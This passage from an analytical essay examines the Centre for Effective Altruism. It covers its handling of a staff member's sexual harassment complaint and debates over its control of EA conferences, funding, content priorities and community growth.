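The most serious failure to become public since CEA stopped updating the list concerned one of its own staff. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, published on 27 February 2026, Frances Lorenz described how CEA handled the harassment she experienced while working there. According to Lorenz, a colleague wrote a document about her in November 2024 and sent it to several people, including human resources staff and the chief executive, Zachary Robinson. For about nine months, she says, nobody in the leadership told her about it or acted to protect her. She found out informally from one of the recipients and then contacted CEA's community health team. She understands that the team tried to step in but that CEA told it to leave the matter to human resources.

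Lorenz made a formal complaint in August 2025. CEA's own legal staff conducted the interviews, and an outside lawyer concluded that the conduct met the definition of harassment. In October CEA told her that it would order the two of them to have no contact, train its managers and update its policies. It would still invite both to the same events, and they would keep working in the same office. Lorenz resigned.

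She then appealed to the board, which appointed an outside investigator. According to Lorenz, the investigator found that the conduct was sexual harassment under the Equality Act 2010, and that CEA had not taken the reasonable steps to prevent it that British law requires. She later added that managers had failed to recognise the harassment, and that the investigator had seen no evidence that they recognised it and ignored it.

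CEA did much more after this second finding. Robinson sent Lorenz a written apology, which she thought was genuine, and the colleague left. CEA also hired an experienced human resources manager, introduced a new policy and reached a settlement with Lorenz that had no confidentiality clause. Lorenz could not tell whether the investigator's report had changed the leaders' minds or they were responding to her plan to publish.

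Robinson apologised publicly on 3 March. He wrote that people at CEA, himself included, had caused real harm, and that CEA should have investigated without waiting for Lorenz to act. He explained that human resources had received the document as a complaint about a colleague's behaviour, and that staff had concentrated on assessing that complaint in confidence and had failed to investigate the rest of the document. He said the law limited what more he could disclose.

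Lorenz did not accept this explanation. She thought the document could hardly count as a confidential complaint, because at least 11 people in an organisation of about 50 eventually had access to it. She also pointed out that she would never have known about it if everyone had followed CEA's procedures. Another reader asked why a worried staff member had gone to Lorenz instead of raising the problem within CEA. Some readers called for the leadership to resign, while others warned that legal duties might prevent individuals from defending themselves.

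Robinson's explanation fits the first nine months better than the later period. By October 2025 CEA had an outside lawyer's finding of harassment, so its staff could no longer have overlooked the problem. Its response still left Lorenz feeling that she had to resign. Bruce, a forum commenter, made much the same objection.

The case gives mixed support to Dalton's view that the board can hold CEA to account. The board commissioned the investigation that produced the stronger finding, but by then Lorenz had resigned. New policies had not been enough either, since Lorenz says that CEA had already updated its anti-harassment policy after mishandling an earlier case, apparently that of Owen Cotton-Barratt. Even an up-to-date mistakes page might have left her case out, because the page focuses on mistakes that affected outsiders.

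Robinson appears to have kept his post, since he later commented as chief executive on another organisation's choice of staff. In *Discrimination in AI safety* (October 2026), Lorenz announced that she and two others were collecting confidential accounts of harassment and discrimination in AI safety and the wider EA community. They plan to ask funders to require minimum standards from the organisations they fund. One of those funders is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), CEA's main source of money. If it agreed, CEA would have to meet the standards to keep that funding.

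## Does CEA control too much of the community's events, money and platforms?

CEA's mistakes do more damage because members of the EA community often have no alternative to it. CEA runs the main conferences and the main forum, and since 2025 it has also run one of the few funds for projects that build the community. Critics say that CEA crowds out people who might do the same work better, controls access to events and money, and steers opinion towards the causes its own staff favour.

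### Crowding out

CEA has largely conceded that it crowded people out in its early years. It says that by running so many projects it was "staking a claim" on work that others might have done better, such as funding good projects. The missed dates for EA Grants made this worse, because each announcement gave anyone thinking of starting another fund a reason to wait.

The anonymous 2022 audit of CEA's work recommended that several organisations offer the same services, so that people would have an alternative if one failed. The auditor accepted that specialisation may have suited a small movement with little money, but thought EA had outgrown it. The auditor also thought funders were too quick to assume that CEA was the best candidate for any community project, and noted that hardly anyone served mid- and late-career people, since both CEA and 80,000 Hours concentrated on the young.

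The harm from crowding out depends on whether anyone else would have stepped in. In his 2023 essay on decentralisation, MacAskill gave the example of a child drowning in a pond. A rescuer who keeps out others who would have helped takes on a heavier responsibility than one who helps when nobody else would. MacAskill thought many arguments in EA came from this difference. Staff believe that without their imperfect work nothing would be done, while critics believe that the staff are keeping out others who would help.

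Having several providers also works better for some services than for others. In a 2024 forum debate, one commenter argued that rival conferences can coexist, but that two EA groups at one university would compete for the same few students and probably both fail. On this view, CEA may just have run a better conference than anyone else. One of EA Global's founding organisers disagreed, saying that CEA had taken over an earlier conference from Leverage Research because both organisations wanted a single annual gathering. If so, CEA's dominance in conferences was partly deliberate, and CEA owes the community more of a say than an ordinary event organiser would.

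### Who gets into EA Global

According to *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, CEA chooses the content and handles admissions for EA Global, while local organisers do both for the EAGx conferences, with funding and support from CEA. People go to EA Global to find mentors and jobs, so someone who is rejected can miss those opportunities as well as the talks.

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander proposed opening EA Global to anyone who wanted to come. He concluded that CEA was keeping the conference small by choice, since about 1,500 people had attended the latest one, compared with 13,000 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. He also doubted that anyone could reliably pick out promising people. He thought that in his early twenties, when he was teaching English in Japan for $20,000 a year, he would have looked among the least promising members of a student group that later invited him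 to give advice.

Alexander also worried that CEA would select people who fitted its idea of promise and so miss new ideas. He best remembered a conversation at the 2017 conference with a recovering alcoholic who wanted to reduce the social pressure to drink and had studies to support his case. Some conscientious people had stopped applying because they did not want to take someone else's place. Alexander was one of them, and when he mentioned this in a group of five, two others said they had too. He suggested opening the conference and keeping only the networking app selective.

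Eli Nathan, who led EA Global for CEA, replied that attendees weren't taking places from other applicants, because CEA admitted everyone above a fixed bar. Attendees consistently valued one-to-one conversations most, and he thought newcomers would get less out of them. He also feared that the people everyone wanted to meet would be less eager to attend an open event. In a survey of attendees after the 2022 San Francisco conference, 53 per cent wanted the same number of people, 34 per cent wanted more and 14 per cent wanted fewer, though Nathan acknowledged that all the respondents had been admitted.

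CEA's own acceptance email had told applicants something different, asking those who could not attend to give up their spot for another applicant. Nathan blamed an old template and changed it. One reader, who still had a "Speaker" badge from 2018, had not applied for years because she assumed CEA would not want her. Alexander guessed, using figures he called made up, that if CEA rejected 1,000 people a year, the movement might lose 100 of them. Nathan said CEA had found that rejection did discourage people, but that the effect was relatively small. Nathan was more worried about people who never applied.

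CEA has kept its selective admissions policy for EA Global. Zach and Oscar report that in 2025 it held its biggest EA Global yet without lowering its admissions standard, and that attendees gave it the highest satisfaction score in four years. This weakens the case for keeping the event small, but it does not test Alexander's proposal, since everyone there had passed the same admissions process. CEA also increased the number of EA Summits, another event series, from three to nine. More people can now attend an event, but CEA still decides who gets into EA Global.

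### Asking a competitor for money

CEA created EA Funds in 2017, separated from it in 2020 so that both could have a narrower focus, and took it back on 1 July 2025. The merger matters most for the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for work on the community itself. The fund is an obvious place to seek money for a rival forum or a new service for local groups. Its managers now work within CEA, and CEA checks the grants they recommend for legal compliance and other risks before any money goes out, so these applicants need approval from an organisation whose own programmes their projects might replace.

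When they announced EA Funds' merger with CEA, Caleb and colleagues acknowledged that it could make funding harder to get for projects that "compete" with CEA, and that grant-makers might favour CEA's interests "in a way we cannot entirely eliminate or correct for". They thought stability was worth the risk. EA Funds had a turnover of at least $10 million a year and made grants in several countries, but it had only two full-time employees and depended heavily on EV, which was closing. CEA already had, or was hiring, the finance and legal staff that EA Funds would need.

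They also restricted donations to each fund to that fund's grants and said the funds would not pay CEA's operating costs. These rules stop CEA from spending donors' money on itself, but they would not stop a grant-maker from turning down one of CEA's rivals. To guard against that, Caleb and colleagues relied on a shared commitment to doing good, invited feedback and said they would welcome other funders. They proposed no separate procedure for applications from CEA's competitors. Outsiders would also find it hard to detect any bias, because a list of grants does not show which projects a fund refused.

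So far the Infrastructure Fund has gained little of the promised stability. In February 2026 Zach and Oscar said it was in "maintenance mode" until CEA could hire a full-time leader. Loic Watine, who became director of EA Funds that January, was still looking for one in April, and admitted that some applicants to the funds had waited too long for decisions. The Animal Welfare Fund did much better, raising $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. But it had a full-time chair before the merger took effect, and Watine gave much of the credit to full-time leadership. His explanation supports hiring full-time leaders, which an independent EA Funds might also have done.

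CEA has since brought its two sources of money for local groups closer together. Previously, a group that did not qualify for CEA's Community Building Grants could apply to the Infrastructure Fund, which CEA did not control. Watine announced that the fund's new head would oversee both programmes, though each would keep its own money. He also wrote that the fund is valuable partly because it supports work that CEA would not prioritise. That is a sound principle, but a group that has fallen out with CEA now has fewer independent places to apply for funding.

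### Whose priorities?

For years CEA's materials gave what many members thought was too much space to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The 2018 second edition of its *Effective Altruism Handbook* concentrated on risks from AI. One reader calculated that 45.7 per cent of the pages on causes were about AI. Another noticed that the articles on animals and global poverty gave more than half their length to reasons not to choose those causes.

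From late 2017 to early 2021, the reading list on the homepage of effectivealtruism.org covered several longtermist causes but not global poverty, which was then the most popular cause in the community's survey. CEA also ran an annual EA Leaders Forum, to which it increasingly invited people from longtermist organisations. In 2019, three CEA staff voted on the guest list and one of them made the final decision. CEA then published the guests' priorities as those of EA "leaders".

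Dalton, who produced the 2018 handbook, conceded in December 2019 that CEA had "a history of pushing longtermism in somewhat underhand ways". He said people could reasonably be suspicious of CEA's choice of causes, and he wanted it to find a method that nobody could game, such as paying a contractor to survey people who had spent more than two years comparing causes. He later said that content should reflect the range of expert views, and guessed that 70 to 80 per cent of it should therefore cover longtermist work or existential risk. In 2022 he lowered the figure to about 60 per cent.

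That lower figure is close to the one critics were already complaining about. *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it* counts 11.5 hours of talks on existential risk at EA Global in 2018, 4.5 on animal welfare and 3 on global poverty, which puts existential risk at about 60 per cent. Dalton and his critics therefore disagreed less about the content than about whether it should reflect the views of experts or members. CEA says the advisers it has used since 2018 have made the conference more representative. This is plausible for animal welfare, which CEA admits it had neglected in 2015 and 2016, but much less plausible for global poverty.

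CEA's defenders have argued that its priorities are not so unusual. *New data suggests the 'leaders'' priorities represent the core of the community* argues that critics compared the Leaders Forum with too broad a survey. If committed members share the leaders' priorities, CEA did not simply impose its staff's opinions on an unwilling movement. But committed members are likely to have spent the most time with CEA's handbook and at its conferences, so CEA may have partly caused the agreement.

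CEA consulted critics before the next edition of the handbook, stopped using the name "Leaders Forum" and broadened its website and advanced online course. In October 2022 it published a policy, *CEA’s Approach to Moderation and Content Curation*, which accepts that CEA often represents EA as a whole and has a duty to be thoughtful about how it does so. After stepping down, Dalton drew attention to the policy in a forum post, also called *CEA’s approach to moderation and content curation*. He was unsure whether he had handled the issue well, and did not want to constrain his successors.

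In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024), Robinson committed CEA to promoting EA's principles ahead of work on particular causes. He did not promise to match members' priorities, and he said openly that CEA's dependence on Open Philanthropy limited him. He thought it would probably be wrong to spend money from Open Philanthropy's global catastrophic risks team on a conference purely about animal welfare. One commenter compared CEA to a "Center for Medical Studies" that gets 80 per cent of its money from people interested only in cardiology. The commenter wrote that such a centre may concentrate on cardiology but should not use a name that suggests it speaks for all of medicine.

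### Should members have a say?

All three complaints raise the question of who can overrule CEA. About ten EA members, writing anonymously in *Doing EA Better* (2023), called the movement's decision-making "oligarchic, opaque, and unaccountable". They argued that EA has no official leader, but that a few people at Open Philanthropy control most of the money, and a few others decide who attends EA Global and handle the press and complaints. Members can criticise a decision only after it has been made, when it may be too late to prevent the harm. They wanted randomly selected members to deliberate on major questions, and small budgets for experiments in collective grant-making.

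They stayed anonymous because they feared losing funding and access to EA events. This shows that some committed members thought funders or CEA would punish them, though it doesn't prove that either would have. Their best evidence is about Open Philanthropy's money, and they say less about particular decisions at CEA. Their remedy also needs an agreed list of members, which EA does not have, and whoever drew up that list would gain a good deal of power. The 2022 auditor had run into the same problem when asking whether the community should have representatives on CEA's board, and then who would count as the community.

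Later in 2023, MacAskill argued that a movement can be centralised in some respects and not in others. He thought EA was very decentralised in ownership, fairly decentralised in membership and the flow of information, and somewhere in the middle in culture and decision-making. In his view, it had the drawbacks of both centralisation and decentralisation, because many people treated it as a single body although nobody could coordinate it like one. As a result, people left gaps unfilled, believing that someone at the centre was dealing with them.

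On balance, MacAskill favoured less centralisation, mainly because he doubted that anyone could make stronger central control work. He also valued competition and worried about institutions becoming rigid. He thought the best arguments for centralisation were that a central body can deal with bad actors and that centralising keeps options open. He suggested that CEA might change its name or split into several projects. *Doing EA Better* instead recommends that members share in central decisions. MacAskill would still be interested to see CEA's next head try to lead the movement, if that person wanted to and could earn the legitimacy to do so.

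In 2024 Robinson described the community as CEA's team rather than its customers. Several members objected that CEA has influence only because they trust it to act on their behalf. In its strategy for 2025 and 2026, CEA went further and promised to take more responsibility for "stewardship" of the community instead of passively providing services. It added that stewardship does not mean ownership and that it does not want to be the only leader.

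Zach and Oscar reason that if the community's future depends on CEA, CEA must keep growing. One could as easily conclude that the community should depend on CEA less. CEA has asked members for their views but given them no formal power over its strategy, so its claim to legitimacy depends mainly on its results.

### The dispute over growth

Harri Besceli, a former CEA staff member, agrees in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* (May 2026) that the movement needs a steward but thinks CEA is taking it in the wrong direction. Besceli managed Community Building Grants from 2018 to 2021 and worked for the Infrastructure Fund from 2025 until March 2026.

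Besceli's main objection is that growth targets discourage open inquiry. EA's supporters often describe it as a question (how to do the most good) rather than an ideology. But CEA tracks how many people move through an "engagement funnel" towards high-impact careers and donations. If the people running the funnel already know which careers count as high-impact, newcomers are not really being asked an open question.

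The best evidence for this comes from Besceli's time at CEA. Community Building Grants evaluated local groups mainly by examples of members who had gone on to promising jobs. Organisers who gave career advice therefore had a financial interest in what people decided. Besceli now considers this a mistake but finds it hard to say what effect it had.

Besceli also objects to CEA's plan for "honest and positive" messaging, and asks what CEA will do when the truth is not positive. After FTX collapsed, CEA focused on repairing EA's brand. Besceli thinks people had lost trust in EA, partly with good reason, because its leaders had celebrated Bankman-Fried. Better governance might fix that, but better publicity would not. The larger claim that EA "is dying" has weaker support. It relies mostly on Besceli's impressions of long-standing members who have drifted away, and on a 2022 Twitter poll in which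 70 per cent of respondents called EA an ideology.

CEA's head of growth replied that a question helps no one unless people act on it, and that CEA needs measurements to know whether they do. The head of growth accepted that every measure has flaws and that growing faster and growing more slowly both have drawbacks, and asked for evidence of where CEA was damaging the community's health. Besceli's account of the grants programme provides at least some of that evidence.

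Several readers disagreed with Besceli. Tristan Katz argued that EA has always been about acting on answers, and compared group organisers to science teachers, who explain what is known while encouraging students to question it. Another reader doubted that EA's views on existential risk deserved to be taught with the same confidence. A third cited a 2024 survey in which overall satisfaction had held steady. Longer-standing members were less satisfied, as Besceli suspected, but about as likely as newer ones to expect to stay. The survey came too early to measure the effects of CEA's growth strategy.

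CEA's figures for 2025 do not settle the argument either. The growth of 20 to 25 per cent shows that more people used CEA's programmes at every level of engagement, while comparable spending rose by only 0.4 per cent. That is a good result for CEA, but it does not show that the movement grew as much, because CEA counted only its own programmes and added to them during the year, including a careers course and a jobs and opportunities board. Zach and Oscar use the figures to answer talk of EA's death, but Besceli was worried about how members think, which attendance figures cannot measure.

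One commenter suggested paying for local groups through members' subscriptions, so that organisers would answer to the people who attend. Another had argued for this in London and thought donors were easier to persuade than the organisers, who already had guaranteed salaries from foundations.
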